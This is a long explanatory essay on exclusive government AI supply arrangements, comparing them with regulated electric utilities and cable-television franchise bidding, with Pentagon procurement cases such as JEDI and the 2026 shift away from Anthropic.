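# Exclusive Government AI Franchises and the Risk of Entrenched, Unaccountable Power

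## What an exclusive government AI franchise is

In an exclusive franchise, a public authority gives one company the right to be the only supplier of a service for a set term. Governments have long granted such franchises for electricity, water and cable television. Under an exclusive government AI franchise, one company would supply the AI that a health service, a tax authority or a defense ministry depends on, and no other company would be allowed to supply it, or none realistically could. The company could be a frontier lab, which trains AI models at or near the best current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or a firm that builds software around other companies' models.

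Such grants raise political as well as commercial concerns. A government that cannot run its tax system without one company has few ways to discipline that company, and the company may gain influence over public decisions without voters' approval. The severity of the risk depends a good deal on whether the exclusivity comes from a law, a contract, or only circumstances.

### By law, by contract, or only in practice

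The European Union defines exclusivity by law in *Directive 2014/23/EU* (2014), which governs concession contracts. An "exclusive right" is one that a competent authority grants through a law, regulation or published administrative provision. It must limit an activity to a single operator and substantially affect the ability of others to carry it out. (A right that limits the activity to two or more operators is a "special right".) A public body that would prefer another supplier cannot choose one until somebody changes the rule. Exclusivity by law is still rare for AI labs.

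An exclusive contract binds only the buyer that signed it, and only for the contract's scope and term. The best-documented example in government computing is the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a 2018 US Defense Department plan to buy up to $10 billion of cloud computing from a single company over as long as ten years. The software company Oracle challenged the plan before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor that also rules on contract protests, and lost. According to GAO's decision, *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), the department aimed to put 80 percent of its current applications on JEDI, though it did not intend JEDI to be its only cloud.

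The third form is de facto exclusivity, where a government has one supplier and no usable alternative, although no law or contract forbids a second. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described the department's past reliance on Anthropic this way: "We were single-threaded on one vendor" (Washington Technology, *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). British local government offers a milder example. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists for *Fault Lines* (2026). One described councils as "sort of at the mercy of vendors", and another described a market with very few specialist providers. The sample is small and drawn partly from the researchers' own networks, and the market described still has more than one supplier. But the interviews show how dependence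 can build up without anyone deciding on it. De facto exclusivity may attract no scrutiny until something goes wrong, whereas a law has to pass through a legislature and a large single award invites protests.

### Terms for describing dependence on a supplier

The traditional justification for an exclusive franchise is natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply a service more cheaply than two or more could. Local electricity wires are the standard example, since a second set of cables along the same street would cost a lot and barely improve service. Several companies already sell frontier models to the same government departments, so an AI monopoly would usually need some other justification.

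Switching cost is what a buyer must spend or risk to replace one supplier with another. Suppose a tax authority has used one lab's model for five years to screen returns. To change labs, it would have to test the new model on its own cases, rewrite the software that feeds returns to the model, retrain its staff and accept some risk of errors during filing season. Lock-in occurs when those costs are so high that the authority stays with a supplier it would not choose if it were starting over.

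Procurement rules can reinforce lock-in. Most systems allow a sole-source award, a government contract given to one firm without competition, in limited circumstances. Under the British government's *Guidance: Direct Award* (2026), a public body may use one to buy again from its existing supplier if switching would bring in incompatible goods or services and cause disproportionate technical difficulties in operation or maintenance. The guidance gives the example of a seaport that needs new engines to fit its old cranes. The rule is sensible in any single case, but it means an earlier purchase can become the legal ground for the next one.

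Two contract terms give the buyer a chance to change vendors. A re-tender is a new competition for a contract when its term ends. A break clause lets the buyer leave or decline to extend at a set point, though it helps little if switching is impractical. JEDI had several such points, because the department committed to only two years and held options for three, three and two more. The department said it would use the options only if they were the most advantageous way to meet its needs, and it planned to require a "detailed portability plan" from the winner. According to HeraldNet's *Pentagon eases secrecy over cloud contract*, critics replied that the department was unlikely to start over with a new vendor after two years.

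An audit right is a contractual or legal power to inspect a supplier's costs, records, systems or models. Its scope matters, since an agency might be allowed to check a lab's invoices but not to test its model. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or buyer comes to serve the firm it is meant to supervise. This can happen through bribery, or because the regulator or buyer depends on the firm for the technical knowledge needed to judge the firm's work.

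### Why a state might choose one lab

Governments can have good reasons to prefer a single supplier. The JEDI record is useful because officials had to defend their reasons for wanting one, both in writing and under questioning.

Security clearance is the most concrete barrier. Software for secret networks needs lengthy review and adaptation, and Michael said that once the Pentagon had integrated one company's model into classified systems, it could not easily switch on a few others. A Reuters report, carried by ARY News as *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, put the time needed to bring a supplier onto secret and top-secret networks at 18 months or longer. After the department fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, newer entrants said the process took less than three months, which suggests that the government could remove much of the barrier itself.

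The JEDI contracting officer argued that security inside a single cloud is largely standard and automatic, while links between clouds require complex manual configuration that is prone to human error and opens new routes of attack. A senior official in the department's digital service testified that adopting one vendor's cloud was "a big lift already" and that the department lacked the technical experts to do it well with several vendors at once. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that reads patient records or intelligence files, because each additional supplier adds another connection to secure.

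A single supplier also gives the government one party to hold accountable. When a system combines several companies' products, each company can blame the others for a failure, and the agency that combined the products may end up responsible for faults in how they work together. A supplier responsible for the whole system has less room to shift blame, provided that the agency can find out what happened.

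A buyer that offers all its business to one winner can ask for a better price than a buyer that divides it. The contracting officer found that a single award would bring more favorable pricing and that the cost of administering several contracts would outweigh the benefits. Economists call this competition for the field, in which firms bid to be the sole supplier instead of competing for customers afterwards. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1968 that such bidding could restrain a monopolist's prices.

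Finally, an exclusive deal may be faster. One negotiation and one integration should take less time than four, and a state that believes it is in a military race may care about speed most. JEDI, however, was slow. The department awarded the contract to Microsoft in 2019 and scrapped it in July 2021 after years of wrangling with the industry, saying that the contract no longer met its needs, as Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported for Bloomberg. Its replacement, a $9 billion contract of December 2022, went to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon together, according to PBS's *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms* (2022). A winner-take-all award gives the losers a strong reason to fight it, and the dispute can take as much time as the simpler integration would have saved.

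GAO accepted the department's reasons, but it tested whether the department's judgment was reasonable, a much lower bar than showing that one supplier was the better choice. The department's own market research had found that most of the industry recommended multiple awards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense’s JEDI Cloud Program* noted that opponents suggested a single award could restrict later competition.

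### How governments buy AI now

The broadest count of US government AI purchases comes from the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found AI contracts at 28 federal agencies, up from 17 in 2022. The Defense Department had 1,319 of these contracts, up from 254.

These figures make the direction of growth clear enough, but not its exact rate. Denford and colleagues counted contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, so a purchase of ordinary software with a model inside it may not appear. The three batches of data also cover periods of different lengths: October 2016 to January 2022, January 2022 to September 2023, and September 2023 to March 2026. The 2024 figure for the Defense Department alone is 657 contracts, but the whole 2024 batch contains 489, so some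 of the counts probably include older contracts.

Headlines about the contracts' value can also mislead, because they tend to quote the potential value rather than the amount committed. In the latest batch, the government had obligated, or committed, $7.2 billion. That is about 8 percent of the $91.8 billion the contracts would be worth if agencies used every option and placed every order. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of that potential value.

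The count also doesn't measure exclusivity, because an agency with a dozen AI contracts may still depend on one supplier for its most important task. Large, established vendors hold most of the contract value, while 87 percent of firms have only one or two contracts. A significant number of awards involved no competition, which Denford and colleagues read as a sign that agencies believed only one firm could do the work.

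The clearest attempt at a multi-supplier alternative came on July 14, 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. According to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025), the two-year contracts were for developing "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps as well as answering questions. The department did not specify which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

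Contract documents released through a lawsuit show a closer relationship than the announcement suggested. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the four companies agreed to build prototypes, advise the department on its AI strategy, and forecast the risks of coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the outlet that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. This is the knowledge problem behind regulatory capture, and it can arise with four suppliers as well as one.

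The four contracts also did not give the Pentagon four usable suppliers. Michael's remark about a single vendor came ten months after the awards and concerned classified systems, where Anthropic's model was the one in place. In May 2026 the department cleared SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for its classified networks, with the stated aim of preventing "AI vendor lock", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026). It soon added Oracle. Officials had planned for several suppliers on the department's unclassified chat portal, GenAI.mil, but it too opened with one, Google's Gemini, in December 2025. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined more than eight months later, on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

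### The layers of a government AI system

The companies on the May list don't all sell the same thing. A government AI system has several layers, and a state can have plenty of choice at one layer and none at another.

| Layer | What the supplier provides | Pentagon example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Servers, storage, networking and the basic tools for running software | JEDI, later the four-company contract |
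| Data platform | Software that gathers an organization's data and builds working processes on it | Palantir's Maven Smart System |
| Model | The trained AI that reads, writes and reasons | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Application | The product that staff actually use | ChatGPT Mil, on the GenAI.mil portal |

Palantir and a frontier lab can supply the same system, because Palantir sells a platform and the lab sells a model. Users of Maven reach the labs' models through Palantir's software. This matters for judging how locked in a government is. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and it had finished the Maven portion months earlier, Michael told reporters (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's platform stayed in place throughout. Replacing the model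 took months, but replacing the platform would probably be a much larger job, because it holds the data connections and its users' daily routines depend on it. Adding more model suppliers would not make that job easier.

### Who sets the price, who can inspect, who can leave, and who decides

Four questions help to compare arrangements as different as an electric utility and a military AI contract.

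The price may be set by a regulator, through a competition, or by the supplier. Regulators set electric utilities' prices, for example, to cover allowed costs plus a permitted return on capital. A low opening price may not last, since a lab that sells to agencies for a dollar in the first year can charge more once they depend on it.

A description of a franchise should identify who has the power to inspect the model and its records as well as the bills, whether that is the agency that bought the system, an independent auditor, a court, or a citizen whom the system has harmed.

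An agency's formal right to leave its supplier matters less than having a tested alternative. The supplier's freedom to leave also matters, because an agency without a substitute is exposed if the company withdraws, fails or changes its terms.

A government and its AI supplier can disagree over who decides what the system may do. Anthropic wanted contract terms against the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and blacklisted the company, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September 2026, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A sole supplier that can refuse a use has something close to a veto over public policy, but letting the government punish that refusal removes one of the few outside checks on how it uses the system.

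## Electric utilities: a protected monopoly with regulated profits

For more than a century, American states have granted private companies legal monopolies and controlled their prices. In nearly every state, electric companies hold exclusive rights to distribute power in their territories, and a public commission decides what they may charge. Proposals to treat AI labs as utilities often borrow from this arrangement, so this section covers how it came about, how it shapes the companies' spending, and who has gained from it.

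### From city franchises to state commissions

Early electric companies needed franchises from cities to run wires along public streets. Many of these franchises were not exclusive. Geddes's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, an article for the free-market Cato Institute, describes how cities often issued overlapping franchises from 1879 to 1907 and let the companies compete. Some cities ended up with torn-up streets, unused wires and bankrupt companies. In others, companies merged and paid officials to leave them alone. Officials could also extort bribes from an existing company by threatening to license a rival.

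In June 1898, Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company, proposed a different bargain in a speech to the industry's trade association. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints the text. Insull argued that interest was an electric company's largest cost, because it had to invest heavily before it sold anything. Competition frightened investors, who then charged higher interest. It also tended to end in mergers, after which customers went on paying for two sets of equipment. Insull wanted one company to have exclusive control of each territory, and public bodies to set its prices at "cost plus a reasonable profit". The safer the company's position, he argued, the lower its interest rate and prices would be.

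Insull was also trying to prevent public ownership, the stated subject of the speech. Most other utility executives opposed his plan at first, according to Bradley, but came to support it over the following years. By 1910 Insull was writing that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted" to prevent cities from taking over the companies, according to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026).

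Changes in technology strengthened the case for state regulation. The first systems used direct current, which could reach customers only within a small radius of the plant. Alternating current could travel much farther, so companies could build large plants outside the cities. By 1917 a plant of efficient size could serve about a third of an average state's population, according to *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012). A city council was poorly placed to supervise a company that large.

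Public anger also needed a response. According to Ranney in *Taming the jungle of public utilities*, most Wisconsin utilities raised rates and cut back service to survive after a depression began in 1893, and they explained why poorly.

Wisconsin and New York passed the landmark laws in 1907. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Chapter 499* (1907) gave the state's railroad commission jurisdiction over public utilities, including the power to set rates and control new capacity and the sale of securities. A company that wanted to enter the market needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", which let the commission keep rivals out. The law also let the commission convert existing franchises into "indeterminate" ones, which a city could end only by buying the company's assets. Because these franchises had no set term, cities lost the regular chance to choose a different supplier. Twenty-seven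 other states passed similar laws by 1914, according to Geddes.

State commissions had authority over the company that sold power in their state, but much less over its owners. Insull and other magnates built holding companies, which owned shares in the operating companies or in other holding companies. If half the shares give control at each level, someone at the top of a four-level chain can control a utility with one-sixteenth of its equity. Small investors carried much of the risk. The biggest holding companies went bankrupt during the Great Depression, and Insull fled to Europe ahead of charges of larceny and embezzlement, though juries later acquitted him. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which broke up the holding companies and brought the industry under federal regulation.

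### How a commission sets prices

A commission sets prices in a proceeding called a rate case. It first works out how much money the company needs for the year, known as the revenue requirement:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the capital on which the company may earn a return. It is mostly power plants, wires and other equipment, minus the depreciation that customers have already paid for.

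Suppose a utility has a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 9 percent. Its operating costs are $3.0 billion, its depreciation is $0.5 billion and its taxes are $0.4 billion. The return comes to $0.9 billion, so the revenue requirement is $4.8 billion. If the company sells 40 billion kilowatt-hours, it charges an average of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Only the last term of the formula includes profit. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* explains that operating costs generally pass through to customers without a markup. If the company cuts $300 million from its payroll, the commission will reduce its revenue by the same amount at the next rate case, and its profit will not change.

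Depreciation repays investors' original outlay but also shrinks the rate base. Without new investment, the utility in the example would begin the next year with a rate base of $9.5 billion and earn $855 million instead of $900 million. It has to keep building to hold its profit steady. American Affairs calls this a "spend more, make more" system.

The commission also has to choose the allowed return. The Supreme Court has held that this return should match the returns on other investments with similar risks, but there is no single correct way to apply that standard.

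Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026), an advocacy report in favor of public power, puts the authorized return of private utilities at about 10 percent and their cost of capital at around 7 percent. The 10 percent applies only to shareholders' money, while the 7 percent is an average across shareholders' money and cheaper debt, so the 3-point gap is not in itself evidence of a windfall. A company that raises 60 percent of its capital from debt at 5 percent and 40 percent from shareholders at 10 percent has an average cost of 7 percent.

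There is better evidence that commissions are generous. *Power Play* (Van Orden, 2023) reviews several studies that found commissions authorize higher returns for shareholders than the commissions' own financial models predict.

### Why a regulated company may spend too much on capital

If the allowed return is higher than the true cost of capital, the company has a reason to use more capital than it needs. Averch and Johnson (1962) worked out the theory in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* and applied it to telephone and telegraph companies.

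Call the cost of capital r, the allowed return s and the rate base K. The company's profit above the cost of its capital is then:

Excess profit = (s − r) × K

A utility with a rate base of $10 billion, an allowed return of 9 percent and a capital cost of 7 percent earns $200 million a year above its cost of capital. Each extra $1 billion of capital adds $20 million a year.

The distortion shows up in the company's choice between capital and other inputs, such as labor. An unregulated firm keeps adding capital until the last unit brings in just enough revenue to cover its cost, r. A firm under a binding limit on its return keeps going until the last unit brings in only

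r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tightly the limit binds. Because s is greater than r, this is less than r. The firm therefore behaves as though capital were cheaper than it really is, while it still counts every dollar of wages at full cost.

Suppose a utility needs to cope with rising demand on hot afternoons. It could build $1 billion of new equipment that lasts 40 years, at a true cost of $95 million a year, made up of $70 million for the capital and $25 million for depreciation. Or it could pay large customers $80 million a year to use less power at those times. The payments are cheaper, but the utility earns nothing on them because they are an operating cost. If it builds the equipment, it earns $20 million a year above the cost of capital, and customers pay $115 million instead of $80 million.

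Averch and Johnson also showed that a regulated company may want to expand into other regulated markets, even at a long-run loss. The commission allows a return on the company's combined capital, so captive customers in the first market can cover losses in the second. The company may then drive out rivals that could do the work for less.

Economists have tested the theory with mixed results. Léon Courville, Robert Spann and H. Craig Petersen found signs of excess capital in separate studies of electric companies in 1974 and 1975, but William Boyes found none in 1976. Paul Joskow pointed out in 1974 that commissions do not hold a company to a fixed return from day to day. Prices stay in place until the company or a consumer group asks for a review, and a company that cuts its costs in the meantime keeps the savings.

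Regulation can also give utilities an incentive to underinvest. Overspending pays off only when the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital, and a commission under political pressure may set the return too low. In the 1970s fuel and construction costs rose sharply, and commissions resisted letting utilities pass them on to angry customers. They also began to refuse returns on plants they judged imprudent. By 1981 utilities' returns on equity were almost 4 percentage points below the cost of new debt, according to Geddes, and managers became reluctant to build even where the need was clear.

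Recent prices fit the theory but don't prove it. Phenomenal World reports that residential rates at private utilities rose from 8.53 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000 to 16.50 cents in 2024, and that publicly owned utilities charged less every year in that period. But publicly owned utilities also borrow more cheaply and have no shareholders to pay, so they would probably charge less even if private utilities never bought unnecessary equipment.

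Price caps are the main regulatory response to the problem. Britain adopted them when it privatized its telephone company in 1984. The regulator sets a maximum price for several years, rather than working out the company's costs every year, and adjusts it for inflation minus an efficiency target, usually called X. With inflation at 3 percent and X at 2 percent, the company may raise prices by 1 percent. If the utility in the example cut its annual operating costs by $300 million under a cap, it would keep that amount each year until the next review. It would gain as much from saving on equipment as from saving on wages.

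Price caps have problems of their own. A company can also save money by letting its service get worse, so the regulator has to set and check quality standards. When the cap comes up for review, the regulator usually considers the company's costs and capital when setting the next one, which brings back some of the old incentive.

### Whether regulation served customers or companies

All of this assumes that the commission is trying to protect customers. The economist George Stigler challenged that assumption in a 1971 article that became the basis of capture theory.

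Stigler treated regulation as something that politicians supply and interest groups compete to obtain. Politicians have power over prices and who may enter a market, and interest groups offer them votes, campaign contributions and jobs after politics. In an account of Stigler's work (Chicago Booth Review, 1993), the economist Sam Peltzman explains why companies tend to win. If the $200 million excess in the earlier example falls on 4 million customers, each loses $50 a year. Few will study a rate case or organize their neighbors for $50, but the company has $200 million a year at stake and can hire lawyers and economists to defend it.

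The traditional view is that states regulate because the public wants them to correct market failures. Posner, in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, calls this the "public interest" theory. If it is right, regulation should have lowered prices and come first where monopolies were treating customers worst.

Stigler and Claire Friedland had already tested the effect of state regulation on electricity prices in 1962. They compared states in the early 1920s, when about a third still had no commission, and adjusted for income, urbanization, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices were less than 5 percent lower in regulated states, and the statistical evidence for even that difference was weak. The finding shocked economists who had assumed that regulation worked.

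Stigler and Friedland's result was also wrong, because they had miscoded the variable for regulation and mixed up two kinds of logarithm. With the errors fixed, the same data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half, according to Peltzman. The corrected estimate is still only marginally significant, so it is weak support for the public-interest view, but it doesn't show that regulation had no effect.

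Gregg Jarrell's 1978 study, as Geddes describes it, compared states that adopted regulation between 1912 and 1917 with those that adopted it later. Before regulation, the early states had prices 45 percent lower, profits 30 percent lower and output per person 25 percent higher than the later states, after adjustment for differences in demand and cost. Companies in the early states faced real competition and had the most to gain from ending it. After regulation, prices in those states rose 25 percent and profits 40 percent. Lyon and Wilson describe the same result as prices falling more slowly than elsewhere, so customers did not necessarily see their bills jump.

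Jarrell's result may also explain the corrected one from Stigler and Friedland. If prices in the early states began 45 percent below those elsewhere and then rose 25 percent relative to them, they would still have been about 31 percent lower. A researcher who looked only at the 1920s would see cheap power in regulated states and might credit the commissions. The arithmetic is rough because the two studies used different groups of states, but it shows why a comparison at one point in time can mislead.

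Some economists defend state regulation on other grounds, arguing that state commissions may have protected power companies from corrupt city officials. A company could not move a plant once it was built, so officials could threaten the company or hold its rates down. If commissions prevented this, somewhat higher prices could have been the cost of getting plants built. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, found that the pattern of states' adoption of regulation fits this explanation better than a fight over monopoly profits.

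Lyon and Wilson used investment to test the two explanations, since both predict higher prices. If commissions protected companies from extortion, the companies should have built more. If commissions helped them act as monopolists, they should have sold less power at higher prices and needed fewer plants. Using census data from 1902 to 1937, they found that the shift to state regulation came with a substantial decrease in investment. This is probably the best evidence for capture in the early years, although it shows the effects of the laws more than the motives of the people who passed them.

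However, capture is not total or permanent. In the 1970s, rising bills gave customers a reason to organize, and commissions then sided with them against the companies. Peltzman and Gary Becker later extended the theory to cover regulators who serve several groups at once, and Stigler came to accept the change.

### Bribery and campaign money

FirstEnergy, an Ohio electric company, did not need to win arguments in a rate case because it went to the politicians who choose the regulators and write the laws. According to Van Orden, it wanted a friendly lobbyist at the head of the state's utility commission and a law to bail out its nuclear power plants. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted its part in a bribery scheme and accepted a $230 million penalty. A federal jury convicted Larry Householder, the former speaker of the Ohio House, in 2023.

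Companies can often do much the same thing legally. Van Orden describes how Florida's legislature, whose members receive millions of dollars from utilities, changed the rules for the official who represents customers in rate cases. The change forced out the incumbent. His replacement, a former business lobbyist, helped settle the largest rate increase in Florida Power & Light's history.

Van Orden also measured how campaign donations affect the returns that commissions authorize. The 1935 Act had barred utilities from giving company funds to political campaigns. When Congress repealed it in 2005, these donations became legal in 30 states and remained illegal in the 20 that had their own bans. Van Orden compared the two groups before and after the change. After the repeal, commissions in the 30 states authorized returns on equity 0.4 percentage points higher than in the others, worth roughly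 $4 million a year to each utility. Political donations rose by about $46,000 a year per utility.

Profits thus rose by almost 90 times as much as donations, so donations probably don't explain the whole increase. The effect was stronger where state law set no limit on corporate gifts and where legislators helped choose commissioners, as one would expect if the money worked through politicians. But this is a working paper, and a 2021 study of insurance companies found no similar benefit from looser campaign finance rules.

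### Applying the formula to an AI lab

No state commission sets a frontier lab's prices this way. If one tried, it would first have to decide what belongs in the rate base.

A regulated lab would most obviously earn its return on chips and data centers, but only on those it owns. Labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, and rent is an operating cost, which earns no return. A lab could therefore raise its profit by buying a data center it now rents, without improving its service. Some cloud companies are also major investors in the labs they supply. A commission that could inspect the lab's books but not the cloud company's might approve inflated computing bills. State commissions once had a similar problem with the holding companies, which kept their dealings out of the commissions' reach.

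Training runs are harder to classify. If the commission treats training costs as capital, the lab earns a return on them and has a reason to prefer expensive runs. If it treats them as operating costs, the lab earns no return on its most important work. The asset also loses value quickly. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier and Sanders wrote that frontier models "depreciate within months". A $1 billion model written off evenly over one year would have an average value of $500 million, so a 9 percent return would be only $45 million.

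Chips last longer than models, but not nearly as long as power lines. Large cloud companies have generally written off their servers over about five or six years, and some investors argue that AI chips lose their economic value sooner. The table compares the example utility with a lab that has just bought $10 billion of chips.

| First year, in billions of dollars | Electric utility | Lab, chips last 5 years | Lab, chips last 3 years |
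|---|---|---|---|
| Rate base at the start | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Return at 9 percent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Depreciation | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Return plus depreciation | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Rate base a year later, with no new investment | 9.5 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

With the same rate base, the lab's customers would pay two or three times as much for capital as the utility's customers do. If the commission assumed a useful life of five years for the chips and they became obsolete after three, $4 billion would still be in the rate base. Either customers would have to keep paying for the obsolete chips, or the commission would have to impose the loss on investors, as commissions did with unwanted power plants.

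The lab would also gain little from research that makes its models cheaper to run. Suppose it finds an algorithm that delivers the same service with half the chips. In a competitive market, it could keep the savings until its rivals caught up. Under rate-of-return regulation, its rate base would eventually fall by half to $5 billion, and its annual return would fall from $900 million to $450 million. If capital costs 7 percent, its excess profit would drop from $200 million to $100 million.

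This may overstate the problem. Cheaper AI might attract so much new use that the lab still needs all its chips. The lab would also keep any savings until the next rate case. Electric companies profited from such delays for decades, because their costs fell before commissions cut their rates. But AI costs can change far more between reviews. Reviewing prices every three years might leave the lab with enormous profits, while reviewing them every few months would remove most of the reward for efficiency.

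A price cap would restore that reward, but it works best when the product stays the same from year to year, as a kilowatt-hour does. An AI model's answers change, so a lab under a cap could quietly move a tax authority to a smaller, cheaper model and keep the savings, and the authority would need its own tests to notice.

### Proposals to run AI as a utility

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has described a future in which intelligence is metered like electricity, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (2026). Metering alone would not make AI a natural monopoly, however, and Schneier and Sanders say open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind the leading labs.

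Insull's argument about the cost of capital might apply better to AI, since labs also need huge sums for equipment before they can sell anything. An exclusive government franchise would reassure their lenders by moving the risk to taxpayers and customers. That risk is bigger than it was with copper wire, because AI equipment may be obsolete in three years.

Schneier and Sanders go further than regulation and argue that the United States should nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail in the financial markets, and split each company in two. Product development would work like a national laboratory, with oversight from Congress. The computing side would work like a public power or water utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on how it balances fees against new investment. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

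Public ownership would remove the shareholders who profit from a larger rate base. It would also make capital cheaper, since the US government can borrow at around 5 percent. For the example utility, replacing a 9 percent return with 5 percent interest would cut the annual capital bill from $1.4 billion to $1.0 billion, or 29 percent. For the lab with five-year chips, the bill would fall from $2.9 billion to $2.5 billion, or only 14 percent, because most of it is the cost of replacing chips. But taxpayers would bear any losses on the investment.

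Readers of the essay raised other objections. One argued that no bailout will be necessary if the companies fail, because somebody will buy the pieces. This seems a fair challenge to Schneier and Sanders, who describe the best models as basically commodities. If they are, the government could buy from whoever survives. Another reader warned that the current administration would use a state-owned lab for authoritarian control.

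Insull made a related argument against city-owned power in 1898. He said that when the government both runs and supervises a service, voters cannot reform its management without voting out the party in power. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a government that owned its AI supplier would still need an independent auditor.

In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that AI companies have outgrown national regulators and that governments should supervise them through treaties. Countries could join or leave quickly, and those that took part would receive a larger share of the companies' taxes. To guard against capture and vetoes, Bryson suggests that decisions might need the support of governments representing 70 percent of the population covered.

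Bryson also thinks the companies should help negotiate and shape the laws that will govern them. Regulators would need their technical knowledge. But the electric companies campaigned for state commissions too, and if Jarrell's figures are right, their profits rose by 40 percent in the states that created commissions first.

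## Cable television: auctioning a monopoly and renewing it

A city that wants a single supplier but doubts that a commission will hold down prices can instead let companies bid for the monopoly. American cities did this with cable television, mainly from the 1960s to the 1980s. Like the early electric companies, a cable company needed a city franchise to run its wires along public streets, and the city could choose which offer to accept. Thousands of franchises came up for renewal in the 1980s, so economists can study how a sole supplier behaves after winning a competition and how often cities replace one.

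### The case for an auction

Edwin Chadwick, a Victorian social reformer, proposed in 1859 that where companies could not sensibly compete "within the field", they should compete for it. London, for example, could ask contractors what they would charge each house for clean water. Chadwick expected bids of little more than two pence a week, according to *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996).

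Demsetz revived the idea in 1968 to challenge the textbook view that only a regulator could stop a natural monopolist from charging a monopoly price. He argued that many firms can bid for a contract even if only one will supply the service. Suppose a state makes drivers buy new license plates every year, and one factory can make them more cheaply than two. If the state gives each year's contract to the firm that promises the lowest price per plate, competition among bidders should push that price close to cost.

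MIT's *Franchise Bidding and CATV*, a set of lecture notes from 2003, describes how such an auction could work. The city announces a price and lowers it until only one bidder remains. Suppose three companies could serve a household for $8, $9 and $11 a month. The $11 company drops out first, and the $9 company drops out just below $9. The $8 company then supplies the city at about $9, for a profit of about $1 per household each month. The city doesn't need to know any company's costs. The winner also keeps whatever it saves, so it has no reason to buy unnecessary equipment, which it might do under rate-of-return regulation.

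For the auction to work, companies have to compete on the price they will charge customers. If the city instead sells the franchise to the highest bidder, companies will bid up to the full value of the monopoly profits, and the winner will charge customers enough to recover its payment.

Some franchise auctions have succeeded. Buenos Aires awarded its water concession to the company that offered the lowest price, which was at least 20 percent below what the state-owned company had charged, according to *Franchising and Privatization* (Dnes, 1995).

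The argument depends on several conditions, however. There must be enough qualified bidders, and they must not collude. The city must be able to describe the service so precisely that the bids differ only in price. Costs and technology must stay fairly stable, or the contract must say how the price will adjust. When the term ends, a new winner must be able to take over the old supplier's equipment or do without it. A license-plate contract meets these conditions fairly easily. Demsetz set durable equipment and uncertainty aside as "irrelevant complications", though he thought a losing company could transfer its lines to the winner.

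The legal scholar Richard Posner wanted cities to try the idea on cable, and in *Cable Television* (1970) he urged a period of experimentation with different kinds of franchise. In 1972 he proposed short franchises, with an "open season" in which applicants would sign up residents and the one with the most guaranteed revenue would win. An outgoing company would have to sell its network to its successor, if the successor wanted it, at original cost minus depreciation.

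### Williamson's reply

The economist Oliver Williamson (1976) argued in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* that Demsetz's complications were the central problem. He repeated the argument in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopoly*, a chapter of his 1985 book on economic institutions.

Williamson first pointed out that nobody can write a complete contract, one that states the price and service for every possible change in technology, demand and costs. The city therefore has to choose between a long contract with gaps and a series of short ones.

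Bids for a long contract are vague. A promise of a low price means little unless the city has also fixed the quality. If one company offers a better picture for more money and another offers more channels, the city has no neutral way to rank them. It can compare the bids on a single price, but that price may cover only part of what customers will buy.

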